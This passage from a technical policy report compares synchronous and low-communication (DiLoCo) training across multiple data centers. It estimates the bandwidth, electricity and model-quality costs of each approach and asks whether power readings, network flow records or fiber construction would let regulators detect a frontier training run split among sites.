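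The type of model also affects which method is faster. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialized parts. A large batch still uses all the experts, so data parallelism must exchange gradients for every one. Pipeline parallelism sends the outputs passed between layers, and these don't grow with the number of experts. With 128 experts and an oversubscription of 1:16, Li and colleagues found pipeline parallelism 49 percent faster than data parallelism.

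In the example run, the large batch could cancel that advantage. The run performs about 8 × 10^20 operations per step, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If every token used all one trillion parameters, a step would cover about 135 million tokens. If the model also represented each token between layers by 20,000 numbers of 16 bits, a plausible but invented size, pipeline parallelism would send 43 terabits in each direction per step, compared with 16 for data parallelism. A mixture of experts uses fewer parameters per token, so the same computing would cover more tokens and produce even more traffic. Pipeline parallelism could spread its traffic over most of the step, though, and would then need about 9 Tbps.

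Dai and colleagues tested pipeline parallelism on 64 Huawei chips in three locations, connected by 120 km of fiber with a total capacity of 3.2 Tbps. Starting more microbatches early cut the idle time caused by the links by up to 79 percent but shortened the average step by only about 9 percent. Their network was designed to lose no packets, and their scheduling method depends on that.

### What limits the distance, and what it costs in electricity

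*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) calls fully synchronous training over a wide-area network infeasible and proposes special hardware inside the network to add up the updates in transit. The evidence from NVIDIA and Meta suggests that this is true of ordinary shared links but not dedicated ones. Synchronous training may be feasible across a few hundred or even a thousand kilometers if steps last several seconds, the link has tens of terabits per second of spare capacity and loses very few packets, and the software avoids long series of small exchanges. No company has published a test that meets all these conditions with 100,000 GPUs in different regions.

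Failures limit synchronous training even at a single site, and long links add more parts that can fail. Douillard and colleagues simulated 150,000 chips that each failed once a year, a rate they chose arbitrarily. Useful training took up 72 percent of the available time if the whole run stopped for each failure, and 88 percent if it could continue on fewer chips.

Time lost to the link also increases electricity use. A drop in MFU from 51 to 49 percent would lengthen the example run from 100 to 104 days. At a steady 300 MW, the run would consume 749 gigawatt-hours instead of 720. If the GPUs waited a quarter of a second at each step and used almost no power while waiting, the run would take 105 days and consume about 3 percent more electricity, because cooling and other equipment would keep running.

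The provider could also add chips to finish on time. To make up for a 5 percent loss, it would need about 15 MW more in total, or 2.5 MW at each of six sites. That is a quarter of the 10 MW of ordinary variation assumed for each site, so a monitor could hardly notice it. A link so slow that training took 15 times longer would stretch the run to about four years. A provider without enough bandwidth would have to keep the run on one site or synchronize less often.

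## Bandwidth and model quality when sites synchronize rarely

Sites with slow links between them can still train one model together if each trains its own copy for many steps and they occasionally merge the results. This is called low-communication training, and its main family of methods is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). It can reduce traffic between sites a hundredfold. But the copies drift apart between merges, and the merged model may be slightly worse than one trained synchronously.

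### How DiLoCo works

All sites start with the same copy of the model. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Each site trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data. The chips within a site still synchronize at every step.
2. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start of the cycle.
3. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
4. A second update rule, the outer optimizer, applies the average change to the parameters from the start of the cycle. Every site continues from the result.

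Suppose one parameter has the value 2.00 at the start of a cycle. After 100 steps, one site has lowered it to 1.90 and another to 1.94, an average change of −0.08. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 1.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer uses momentum, so it also takes into account changes from earlier cycles. If the parameter had been falling for several cycles, it could end up well below 1.92. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, this method greatly improves the model compared with plain averaging.

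The theory behind DiLoCo is incomplete, so the case for it is based on experiments. The outer optimizer treats the average change as if it were a gradient, but it is generally not the gradient of any function, as *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges.

DiLoCo also needs more memory, because each site has to store the parameters from the start of the cycle and the outer optimizer's momentum. These add about two-thirds to the memory used by the model and its ordinary optimizer.

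### Average and peak bandwidth

With H at 100, the sites exchange the example run's 16 terabits once every 500 seconds instead of every 5, so the average traffic in each direction falls from 3.2 Tbps to 32 Gbps. If they also round each value from 16 bits to 4, the average falls to 8 Gbps.

A 32 Gbps link would still be too slow for the original version of DiLoCo. The sites send nothing for 500 seconds, then send all 16 terabits at once and wait for the result. At 32 Gbps the exchange would take another 500 seconds, and the run would last 200 days instead of 100. To keep the delay to 5 percent, the sites would have to finish the exchange within 25 seconds. That requires 640 Gbps, which is 20 times the average rate, or 160 Gbps with 4-bit values. Synchronous training needs 64 Tbps for the same delay.

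Waiting of this kind can waste most of the chips' computing time when the network is slow. In *GeoMesh*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 150 million parameters on four different GPUs and limited the connections between them to 580–940 megabits per second, the speeds they had measured between distant Microsoft cloud regions. With H at 50, the GPUs spent 66 percent of their time on the exchange. The fastest one spent another 21 percent waiting for slower GPUs to finish their steps. A large site differs from a single GPU in many ways, but the experiment shows that infrequent synchronization does not by itself keep the chips busy.

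### Sending the model in parts

Streaming DiLoCo spreads the traffic over the whole cycle. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, divided the model into parts of several layers each and synchronized the parts in turn. Each part still trains for H steps between its synchronizations. With two parts and H at 100, for instance, the sites exchange one part at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250.

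The sites also keep training while a part is in transit. When the merged version arrives a few steps later, each site combines it with its own newer version of that part. An equal mix worked well with two copies of the model and a long delay. In Google's later experiments with more copies, it worked better to discard the local version and use the merged one.

If the example run divided its model into 20 equal parts, the sites would start sending a new part every five steps, or 25 seconds. Each part would contain 0.8 terabits, so a 32 Gbps link could deliver it by the time the next one was due. Peak bandwidth would then be no higher than the average, and the chips would not have to stop.

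Douillard and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth the sites would need in order to spend 95 percent of their time computing. For models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit values needed between 1 and 5 Gbps, while synchronous data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbps. Streaming DiLoCo's requirement hardly grew with model size because larger models take longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for the exchange. The simulation ignored the networks inside the data centers. The experiments that tested the method's effect on model quality used two copies of models with at most 4 billion parameters.

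Rounding to 4 bits seems to do little harm. In one of Google's later tests, it increased the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, by 0.09 percent. Rounding to 2 bits increased the loss by 32 percent, and rounding to 1 bit increased it by 83 percent. But the result depends on how the software rounds. Shin and colleagues sent only the sign of each value, which takes one bit, plus the average size of the values in each block of parameters. They report accuracy comparable to DiLoCo's, though for much smaller models than Google's.

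### Training without waiting for the slowest site

Under Streaming DiLoCo, all sites still have to keep pace with one another, so a failure at one can stop the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes that requirement. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A separate program called the syncer runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared version of the model.

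The syncer collects one part of the model at a time from the learners that are ready. It can proceed with a single learner, but it usually waits briefly so that more can take part. It then merges their changes, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data since their last update, and sends the result to all learners. The learners continue training throughout. A learner that fails misses some updates. If it was away for long, it copies the current model from another learner when it returns.

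The grace period was important for quality. Google tested eight learners on two generations of its chips, with the slowest learners 18 percent behind the fastest even before the researchers added random delays. When the syncer waited for all eight, the chips spent 84 percent of their time on useful work. When it waited for only one, that rose to 100 percent, but the average score on a set of vision tests dropped from 37.6 to 25.7. With the grace period, the chips still spent 100 percent of their time on useful work, and the score was 37.0.

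Shin and colleagues' results also show that waiting too little for slow GPUs can make the model worse. They tested a different method in which updates from slow GPUs arrived after the shared model had already changed. After the same amount of training data, the model's perplexity, another measure of prediction error, was 11.7 percent higher than DiLoCo's, which corresponds to a loss about 3.5 percent higher.

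### Google's test across four regions

In Google's test with a 12-billion-parameter model, eight learners were spread across the United States, with two in the South, two in the Great Plains, three in the West and one in the Midwest. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's summary of the work, gives the bandwidth between regions as 2 to 5 Gbps, roughly what existing internet connections between data centers can provide. Training was about as fast as with all eight learners in one data center, because each exchange took less time than a training step and ran in the background.

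The learners synchronized each part of the model every 24 steps, more often than in the example so far. At that rate, the trillion-parameter example would need an average of 133 Gbps, or 33 Gbps with 4-bit values.

Douillard also compares bandwidth, time lost to failures and model quality, but the figures come from different experiments. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers, with 1-second steps and chips computing 95 percent of the time, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbps and synchronous training needed 198 Gbps. The 0.84 Gbps assumes 4-bit values. With 16-bit values it is 3.3 Gbps, so the method itself reduces bandwidth 60-fold and rounding reduces it by another factor of four. With 5-second steps, the requirements fall to 0.17 and 40 Gbps. If the 0.17 Gbps grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the example run would need 34 Gbps, close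 to the 33 Gbps above.

The comparison of time lost to failures also comes from a simulation, with 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, so that one fails about every 26 seconds. The chips did useful work 88 percent of the time with Decoupled DiLoCo, 58 percent with synchronous training that can continue without the failed chips (an ability called elasticity), and 27 percent with synchronous training that stops at every failure. The 58 percent figure is the fairer comparison, because Google's Gemini 2.5 run already used elasticity.

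The gain is smaller at the size of the example run. With 150,000 simulated chips, the closest case to the example's 110,000, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners did useful work 98 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for elastic synchronous training. A run that needs 100 days of useful work would take about 102 days instead of 114. A developer could also get this benefit on a single campus by dividing its chips into several learners.

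Google reports an average benchmark score of 64.1 percent for versions of Gemma 4 trained with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4 percent for those trained synchronously. These scores closely match the paper's results for a 5-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on a trillion tokens. The four-region test used a 12-billion-parameter model with a different design, for which the paper reports only speed. The test therefore shows that the method works over real distances, but not how good the resulting model was.

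Some individual scores differ by more than the averages do, in both directions. After Google trained the 5-billion-parameter models further to follow instructions, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 35.4 on a mathematics test, against 23.8 for the synchronous model, but 18.6 against 21.4 on a general knowledge test. At 9 billion parameters, the largest size compared, the Decoupled DiLoCo model was 0.2 points ahead on text and 0.9 points behind on vision. Differences like these could be largely chance, so the scores can rule out a large loss of quality more reliably than they can measure a small one.

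### How the loss changes with model size and the number of copies

Charles and colleagues at Google measured the effect on quality more precisely. They trained models of seven sizes with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo, using the same amount of data for both methods, and tuned the settings for each size. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was with DiLoCo:

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
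| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

More copies increase the loss, but the difference shrinks as the model grows. Charles and colleagues used these results to fit scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss of larger models from that of smaller ones. The laws predicted that DiLoCo with two copies would do better than data parallelism above several billion parameters. The researchers then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using settings the laws had predicted, and DiLoCo did better at both sizes.

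Surprisingly, a method that communicates less can produce a better model. The outer optimizer seems to be the reason, because DiLoCo had a lower loss than data parallelism even when it trained only one copy of the model and had nothing to merge. A developer with a single site could use the same technique, so comparing several copies with one copy, all under DiLoCo, better isolates how splitting a run affects the loss. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss was 0.3 percent higher with two copies than with one, 0.6 percent higher with four and 1.5 percent higher with eight.

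The amount of training data matters too. In Google's tests of a 2-billion-parameter model, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners scored slightly lower than synchronous training after 26 billion tokens and slightly higher after 1.3 trillion. Developers train frontier models on far more than 1.3 trillion tokens, so this result is encouraging for them.

When Google merged many copies of a model, the changes from different learners pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they partly canceled when averaged. If N changes have the same length and are at right angles to each other, their average is 1/√N as long as each one, or 35 percent for eight learners and 25 percent for sixteen. Google corrected this by averaging the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With sixteen learners, this raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5, though sixteen learners still did slightly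 worse than eight.

The effect of H on model quality is harder to predict for the example run. A larger H gives the copies more time to drift apart, so the loss should eventually rise. But Charles and colleagues kept H at 30 when they fitted the scaling laws, so the laws can't be used to estimate how much the loss would rise with an H of 100. Google also used a lower value, 24, for Decoupled DiLoCo. With H at 30, the example run would need an average of 107 Gbps, or 27 Gbps with 4-bit values, compared with 32 and 8 Gbps at an H of 100. All of these are much less than the 3.2 Tbps needed for synchronous training.

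DiLoCo also worked well with larger batches than data parallelism did. That could help with the main uncertainty in Epoch AI's synchronous design, which depends on very large batches to keep the number of exchanges low.

### What a higher loss costs in electricity

A developer can usually make up for a slightly higher loss by training a larger model on more data. The results for ordinary data parallelism give a rough idea of how much that takes. Between 1.3 and 2.4 billion parameters, computation increased by a factor of 3.4 and the loss fell by 5.4 percent. Assuming that the loss continues to fall at this rate, the extra computation needed to compensate is:

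extra factor = (loss with DiLoCo ÷ loss without)^22

The exponent is 22 because even a small improvement in loss requires a lot of computation. For the 2.4-billion-parameter model, this gives:

| Copies | Extra computation compared with data parallelism | Extra computation compared with DiLoCo on one copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | None | 6% |
| 4 | 6% | 15% |
| 8 | 26% | 38% |

If the 300 MW run were split among eight sites with the same 26 percent penalty, it would consume about 907 gigawatt-hours instead of 720. The developer could run it for 126 days at the same power or add chips and finish in 100 days at 378 MW. With the added chips, each site's share would rise from 37.5 to about 47 MW. At the assumed ordinary variation of 10 MW per site, the detection ratio would rise from 3.8 to 4.7, which would offset a little of the concealment gained by splitting the run.

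This is probably close to an upper limit for a trillion-parameter model, because the penalty for eight copies fell by more than two-thirds between the smallest and largest models in the table. If the penalty kept falling, the run might use only a few percent more electricity. Time saved on failures could offset that extra electricity, although a single-site run could save the same time. The same calculation suggests that the developer would need about twice the computation with the late-update method that Shin and colleagues tested.

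GPUs also use electricity while they wait. *PowerScale*, a study of training on sites with limited power, puts a waiting GPU's draw at 25 to 35 percent of its peak. If the example run used the original DiLoCo and paused for 25 seconds in every cycle, it would take 105 days and use about 3.6 percent more electricity, with most of the increase going to cooling and other equipment that keeps running.

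### Training on spare power

Low-communication training could make use of small or temporary amounts of spare power. PowerScale assumes that each site has a fixed power limit and that training can use whatever power the site's other work leaves free, which varies over time. Nearby sites synchronize often within a regional group, and the groups send combined updates to a global server without waiting for each other. The groups synchronize less often as training progresses and the updates become smaller.

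In a simulation with 100 sites, this approach used up to 3.9 times less energy than a system in which every site reported directly to one server. Both systems have to do the same useful computation, so the single-server system must have spent at least 74 percent of its energy on communication and waiting. The saving would be far smaller for the example run, where pauses add only a few percent.

Google has tested something similar, which it calls scavenging. Researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four learners and added up to twelve more at intervals to imitate computers that become free at certain times of day. With the same total computation, the run finished in 62 percent of the original time, compared with 80 percent for synchronous training, and benchmark scores hardly changed.

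Such a run would be harder to recognize by averaging a site's load over 100 days, because no single site would have to take part for that long. But if training always used all the power that other work left free, the site's total load would stay close to its limit day and night. A billing meter could record that unusually steady load, even if it could not show the cause.

### How far the evidence extends

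None of the developers discussed here has reported training a frontier model with DiLoCo or a similar method. Douillard writes that tightly synchronized training is highly effective for today's most advanced models and presents Decoupled DiLoCo as preparation for later ones. This suggests Google was not yet relying on Decoupled DiLoCo for its largest models in April 2026, though Google did not say so.

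The quality tests are also much smaller than the example run. Training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the example run takes almost 50,000 times as much. *Decoupled DiLoCo* also cites Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that independent participants trained together over the internet in 2026. That model is much larger than those Google used in these tests, but it has only a fourteenth of the example's parameters.

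## What traffic between regions would reveal

Sites that train one model together have to exchange updates, whether every five seconds or every eight minutes. A monitor with meter readings from thirty of a provider's sites doesn't know which six to add together. Records of traffic between the sites could identify them, because the six sites in a run send each other data in amounts that depend on the size of the model. How much of this traffic the monitor can observe depends on who owns the network equipment and who has access to it.

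### Who can see the traffic

The provider sees the most. Its switches and routers count the data that crosses each link, and many also produce flow records, which show each transfer's start time, duration and size, and the machines involved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists bandwidth use and the layout of GPU networks among the information providers already collect for commercial reasons. A provider can often also tell which program caused the traffic. Google Research's *Pulling Back the Curtain on Google’s Network Infrastructure* describes a system that divides long-distance bandwidth among tens of thousands of applications.

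If the provider is training the model itself, an inspector could not rely on these records alone and would need access to the equipment to read its counters or install separate ones. The inspector would also have to know about every link, because a campus may have several fiber routes.

A telecommunications carrier that sells capacity on its own equipment can measure how much data passes through it. If it instead leases out dark fiber, bare glass strands that customers connect to their own equipment, it knows the route, the number of strands and the contract dates, but normally not the traffic. Measuring the brightness of the light would not reveal the traffic either, because the transmitters usually send a continuous signal whether or not there is data to carry. Microsoft has invested in dark fiber for its city, long-distance and undersea routes, so the lessors may know little about the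 traffic on much of its network.

Outsiders see only trenches, building permits and equipment orders. These can show how much data a link between regions could carry, but not how much it actually carries.

### What encryption hides

Companies often encrypt the links between their data centers. According to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), the company encrypts the links of its largest AI clusters with MACsec, a standard that protects data as it passes between two network devices. Someone who tapped the fiber could not read the gradients or recognize them as gradients, but could still measure how much data passed in each direction and when.

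MACsec also hides the internet addresses inside each packet. Someone tapping the link would see only the addresses of the devices at its two ends, which shows that two campuses exchange data but not which machines are involved. Other kinds of encryption, such as the kind that protects websites, leave the machines' addresses visible. Encryption doesn't affect the provider's own flow records if its equipment makes them before encrypting the data.

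Size and timing can be enough to classify traffic. In *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026) describe how to train programs to recognize types of traffic from flow records, which they say still works when the traffic is encrypted. They cover network traffic in general, so their work supports the idea that a training run could be recognized this way but does not test it. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) is pessimistic about finding training spread over many small sites by monitoring internet traffic, though he calls for more research. A few large campuses would exchange far more data than those sites, over far fewer routes.

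### What synchronous training would look like

The example run sends a 16-terabit (2-terabyte) gradient in each direction at every step. Over 1.7 million steps, that adds up to about 3.5 exabytes (3.5 million terabytes) in each direction, or 35 petabytes a day.

The traffic would be unusually regular. With data parallelism between two sites, each site sends the other almost the same amount of data, and that amount stays the same from step to step because the model does not grow during the run. The exchanges continue day and night for 100 days, and they slow down or stop when the training does.

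An observer would need frequent readings to see the individual exchanges. If the sites send their gradients during the last 3.3 seconds of each 5-second step, the link would carry 4.8 Tbps during that time and nothing for the other 1.7 seconds. A counter read every 30 seconds would average six steps and record a steady 3.2 Tbps. Koley and Singh (2026) write in *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks* that such 30-second monitoring usually misses the short bursts of AI traffic, and that Google also takes measurements less than a millisecond apart. For the example run, one reading per second would be enough. The observer could then check whether the traffic and the power use of both sites have the same five-second cycle.

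Traffic records would also give a clue to the model's size, which an electricity meter cannot provide. An exchange of 2 terabytes fits a model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or one with two trillion at 8 bits. The estimate also depends on the software. Li and colleagues explain that the GPUs in Meta's jobs fetched parameters from other buildings as well as exchanging gradients. A model of the same size would therefore have caused more traffic. An inspector who didn't know these details could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

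Pipeline parallelism would also produce nearly symmetric traffic, but its volume would depend on the batch rather than on the number of parameters. At the 43 terabits per step estimated earlier for the example, the link would carry 9.3 exabytes in each direction. If the model's layers were spread over six sites in a row, each site would mostly exchange data with its immediate neighbors.

### What low-communication training would look like

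If the sites train alone for H steps between synchronizations, the traffic falls by the same factor:

| How often the sites synchronize | Data in each direction over 100 days | Average rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every step | 3.5 exabytes | 3.2 Tbps |
| Every 24 steps | 144 petabytes | 133 Gbps |
| Every 100 steps | 35 petabytes | 32 Gbps |
| Every 100 steps, with 4-bit values | 8.6 petabytes | 8 Gbps |

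The timing of the traffic depends on the version of DiLoCo. Under the original, the sites would pause training for about 25 seconds in every cycle to send 2 terabytes each way. A 30-second counter could record these bursts, which would come at nearly regular intervals of almost nine minutes. Under Streaming DiLoCo, which sends the model in parts, the transfers could merge into a steady stream of 32 Gbps.

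Under Decoupled DiLoCo, the timing of traffic would be less regular, because the syncer, which merges the updates, does not wait for every group of chips. But every group exchanges data with the syncer, so flow records could show several sites communicating with the same hub. A monitor would need records from most of the sites to find that pattern.

### The run beside a provider's ordinary traffic

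Google has published the most useful figures for comparison. Its service for copying files between data centers, Effingo, copies exabytes of data daily, according to Nawrot and Morton's *Effingo* (2023). GIXtools' *Google’s scientists lift lid on Effingo at Sigcomm 2024* (2024) gives a more exact figure of 1.2 exabytes a day among dozens of clusters on several continents. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Effingo* (2024) quotes a Google employee who put the rate at about 14 terabytes per second, which comes to the same amount.

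The synchronous example run sends 35 petabytes a day in each direction, about 3 percent of Effingo's volume. At H = 100, the share is 0.03 percent. The run's share of Google's total traffic in 2026 would probably be smaller, because that traffic has grown and Effingo's copies were only part of it.

Ordinary traffic growth could hide a two-site run in the company-wide total. Google's long-distance traffic increased tenfold from 2020 to 2025, according to Koley and Singh, which is 58 percent a year, or 13 percent over a 100-day run. If Effingo grew at that rate, its daily volume would rise by about 160 petabytes during the run. A synchronous run on two sites would add 69 petabytes a day, counting both directions. Google's *How we built Cloud WAN to support businesses* names model training as one source of the new traffic, alongside AI applications, so an increase by itself would not be surprising.

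The run stands out much more on a single route than in the total. If Effingo served 36 clusters and spread its copies evenly among them, each of the 1,260 routes, counting each direction separately, would carry just under 1 petabyte a day. The synchronous run would add 36 times that load to two of the routes, and a run at H = 100 would add about a third of that load. Real traffic is far less even, and some pairs of sites must exchange many times the average, but an analyst still has a much better chance of spotting the run by looking at individual routes.

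Splitting the run among more sites reduces each site's share of the electricity but increases total traffic. With six sites in a ring, each sends 1.67 gradients' worth of data per step. Together they would send about 346 petabytes a day, which is five times as much as two sites would send and 29 percent of Effingo's volume. At H = 100, they would send only 3.5 petabytes a day.

The synchronous run's traffic would be extraordinary outside the large cloud companies. In 100 days, it would send twice as much data in each direction as the 1.77 exabytes that ESnet, the network linking US national laboratories, carried in all of 2024. The low-communication run's traffic would be much more ordinary, at 35 petabytes each way. That is slightly less than the 37.5 petabytes ESnet carried from the University of Chicago to a network hub in Indiana for research at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle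 accelerator near Geneva.

Most other companies publish the capacity of their networks but not their traffic. Microsoft's *Azure networking updates on security, reliability, and high availability* lists a capacity of more than 4 Pbps for its long-distance network. The synchronous run's average traffic would use 0.08 percent of that. An inspector who knows a link's capacity can rule out any run that needs more, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes limiting bandwidth between groups of chips for this reason. But capacity rules out almost no runs on links as large as Microsoft's or Google's.

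### Ordinary transfers that resemble a training run

Much of the ordinary traffic between sites consists of copies, which Nawrot and Morton say are made to protect data against a local disaster, keep it close to users, and balance storage between clusters. Each copy sends data mostly in one direction, although many copies in opposite directions can add up to symmetric traffic. Copies can also be delayed. Effingo is designed to use bandwidth smoothly and move data when the network has spare capacity, whereas a synchronous training run loses computing time whenever an exchange is late. Traffic that stays high when the link is crowded is therefore better evidence of training than a steady volume alone, which copying can also produce.

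Backups of the run itself are harder to tell apart from low-communication training. A full checkpoint of the example run takes roughly 14 terabytes. If the developer saved one every hour and copied it to another region, it would send 336 terabytes a day. At H = 100, the split run sends 346 terabytes a day in each direction. The backup traffic would go only one way, so a monitor who measured each direction separately could tell the two apart, but one who knew only the total might not be able to.

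Training data would add little to the traffic between regions if it were text. By the earlier estimate of 135 million tokens per step, the example run processes about 230 trillion tokens, which take up less than a petabyte at four bytes each. Video and images take far more space, and Converge Digest reports that AI training jobs at Meta require massive data movement between regions. Such transfers could easily exceed the traffic of a low-communication run, and they too go mainly toward the site that does the training.

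Copying a finished model to another region creates little traffic by comparison. For the example model, it takes 2 terabytes, as much as one synchronization. A company might do this whenever it releases a new version, but it would have no ordinary reason to do it every 500 seconds in both directions.

Reinforcement learning could generate as much traffic between two sites as the low-communication run, but only in one direction. During this stage of training, one site may update the model while another uses it to produce the answers it learns from. The second site needs fresh copies of the model, but the text it sends back takes up only about 4 gigabytes per billion tokens. Traffic to the second site would match the low-communication run if the first site sent a new copy every 500 seconds. A regulator might not consider this a false alarm, since both sites are helping to train one model.

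The layout of the network can make these cases easier to tell apart. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that AI data centers usually have a frontend network for loading data and saving checkpoints, and a backend network for exchanging data between chips. If a provider also separates the two on its long-distance links, heavy traffic on the backend link has few explanations other than a shared computation.

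Providers differ in how far they separate AI traffic from other traffic. Microsoft keeps its AI WAN separate from general cloud traffic, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, though the network also carries checkpoints and other AI work. *GGN* (Alimi, Balkanay and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google moved toward a common network by combining two long-distance networks, B2 and B4. Someone measuring only the total traffic on a shared link would have more kinds of traffic to rule out.

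### Recognizing training from flow records

The closest published test comes from a tool for finding faults. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, wanted to learn why training jobs ran slowly on a shared platform. Its users kept the details of their jobs private, so the operator knew which machines each of them had rented but not how many jobs ran on them or how the users had divided each job among the chips. The tool, LLMPrism, works this out from flow records:

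1. It groups GPUs that exchange data, because GPUs in different jobs have no reason to communicate. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines.
2. It looks at the sizes of the transfers between each pair of GPUs. In pipeline parallelism they are all the same, while data parallelism produces several sizes.
3. It looks for longer gaps between data-parallel transfers. Those within a step follow each other closely, so a long gap marks the start of a new step.

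Jiang and colleagues report that one minute of records was enough to identify the jobs and their type of parallelism with 100 percent accuracy. The reconstructed step times were within 0.3 percent of the true ones. The tool has been in use since October 2024 on a platform with hundreds of users. This is good evidence that an operator can find and describe a customer's training run without the customer's help.

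It is much weaker evidence that an inspector could pick a training run out of mixed traffic. The platform exists to train language models, so the tool treats every group of communicating GPUs as a training job and does not have to distinguish training from inference or file copies. On a provider's whole network, a storage server may communicate with thousands of unrelated machines, so the tool's first step would join many separate jobs into one. The tool also needs records for individual GPUs and a map of which machine each belongs to, so it could not work with data from a tapped link.

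There appears to be no published test of such a method on links between regions, and therefore no error rate. Detection from power readings has at least been simulated, which let Kimpson and colleagues measure both missed runs and false alarms. A tool adapted to long-distance links would probably do well with synchronous training, because one minute covers twelve steps of the example run. With the original DiLoCo at H = 100, about five out of six one-minute records would contain no exchange between the sites. The tool would then report two separate jobs, one at each site. An analyst would need hours of records to discover that the jobs were connected.

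Dividing a training run among providers makes it harder to detect, because each provider has records only of its own network. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that programs that classify workloads become less accurate in that case. Each provider could still measure the traffic it sends to the others.

### New fiber as physical evidence

Some links between AI sites are so large that their construction is hard for outsiders to miss. Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025) reports that the link between a single pair of AI sites is twice the size of the global network Meta had built over the previous ten years. Meta usually has to lay new fiber for such a link. Its first links of this kind were shorter than 150 km. Longer ones would also need stations along the route to amplify the light, and with so many fibers these stations would be large enough to require planning permits and more construction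 time.

Meta is now building clusters with 16 to 48 Pbps between each pair of regions, although its largest example, the 1 GW Prometheus cluster, consists of several buildings in what it calls "a single larger region". At 51.2 Tbps per fiber pair, such a link would need between 313 and 938 pairs. Even the lower capacity is more than twice what Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW run requires. A company that builds such a link wants the chips at both ends to work closely together. But the link would be just as useful for many smaller jobs as for one large run, and an observer cannot tell from the fiber trench which it will carry.

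The example run needs far less. It averages 3.2 Tbps, which is 6 percent of the capacity of one fiber pair, and even the most demanding schedule considered earlier needs only two pairs. A large provider may well have that much to spare on existing routes. Microsoft says its network has more than 500,000 miles of fiber. New construction can therefore alert a monitor to sites worth watching, but two existing sites could train a model together without any.

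Low-communication training does not require private fiber. In 2026, Microsoft planned to begin offering customers 400 Gbps ports for connecting to their own buildings or to GPUs elsewhere. The run's average traffic of 32 Gbps would use 8 percent of one port's capacity.

### Less traffic, at a price

Synchronizing infrequently leaves the least evidence on the network and also leaves less in the power readings. If the sites synchronize every 100 steps instead of every step, 99 percent of the traffic disappears, along with the power pattern they would otherwise share at every step. A monitor could therefore lose both kinds of evidence and have no way to check one against the other.

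How much low-communication training reduces model quality depends on the number of sites. With two, it may not reduce quality at all, but each meter still records half of the run. With eight, the developer would need extra chips to make up for lower quality, which would partly offset the reduction in each site's share. A developer that wants many small shares therefore has to accept either the heavy traffic of synchronous training or the loss of quality that comes with many copies.

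If that loss nearly disappears at a trillion parameters, as the trend in Google's tests suggests it might, traffic between sites will become a poor way to find split runs. For now, a developer that rents or owns 110,000 GPUs for 100 days has a strong reason to choose synchronous training, because it has already worked at about that size and the alternative is untested at that scale.

A provider could also deliberately change its traffic pattern, so the absence of a regular pattern does not prove that two sites are working separately. The volume is harder to avoid, because sites that exchange full 16-bit gradients at every step have to send 3.5 exabytes across the link in each direction. An inspector with reliable counters at both ends can measure that volume without knowing what the data contains.

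## How monitoring rules can treat linked sites

An inspector can read the counters on a link between sites only if a rule grants access to it. A rule that treats each site separately gives inspectors no reason to look at the links. Researchers disagree about whether governments can keep monitoring sites or should instead track the chips and the work they do.

### Two views of what to monitor

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate AI through its hardware, told Transformer that fears about training across several sites are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even counting all their sites together. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and companies that rent out chips already know which customers use the most. According to the article, anyone building in secret would also need sites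 too large to hide and fiber links that take visible construction work.

In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report their largest training runs and computing clusters. The department expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds, according to *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart take the opposite view in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, arguing that governments should track chips rather than data centers because better distributed training methods will let many sites act as one. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. In their example, a run that needs 100,000 H100 GPUs is split across 20 sites with 5,000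 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and they think a state could probably hide it. They therefore doubt that the electricity monitoring Wasil and colleagues proposed would expose such a run.

Scher and Thiergart also have practical reasons for tracking chips. Inspectors who visit a data center will want to know whether it holds AI chips and what those chips are doing, but in 2024 more than 80 percent of data-center power went to other kinds of computing. The chips come from fewer than 20 factories, so they are comparatively easy to count there.

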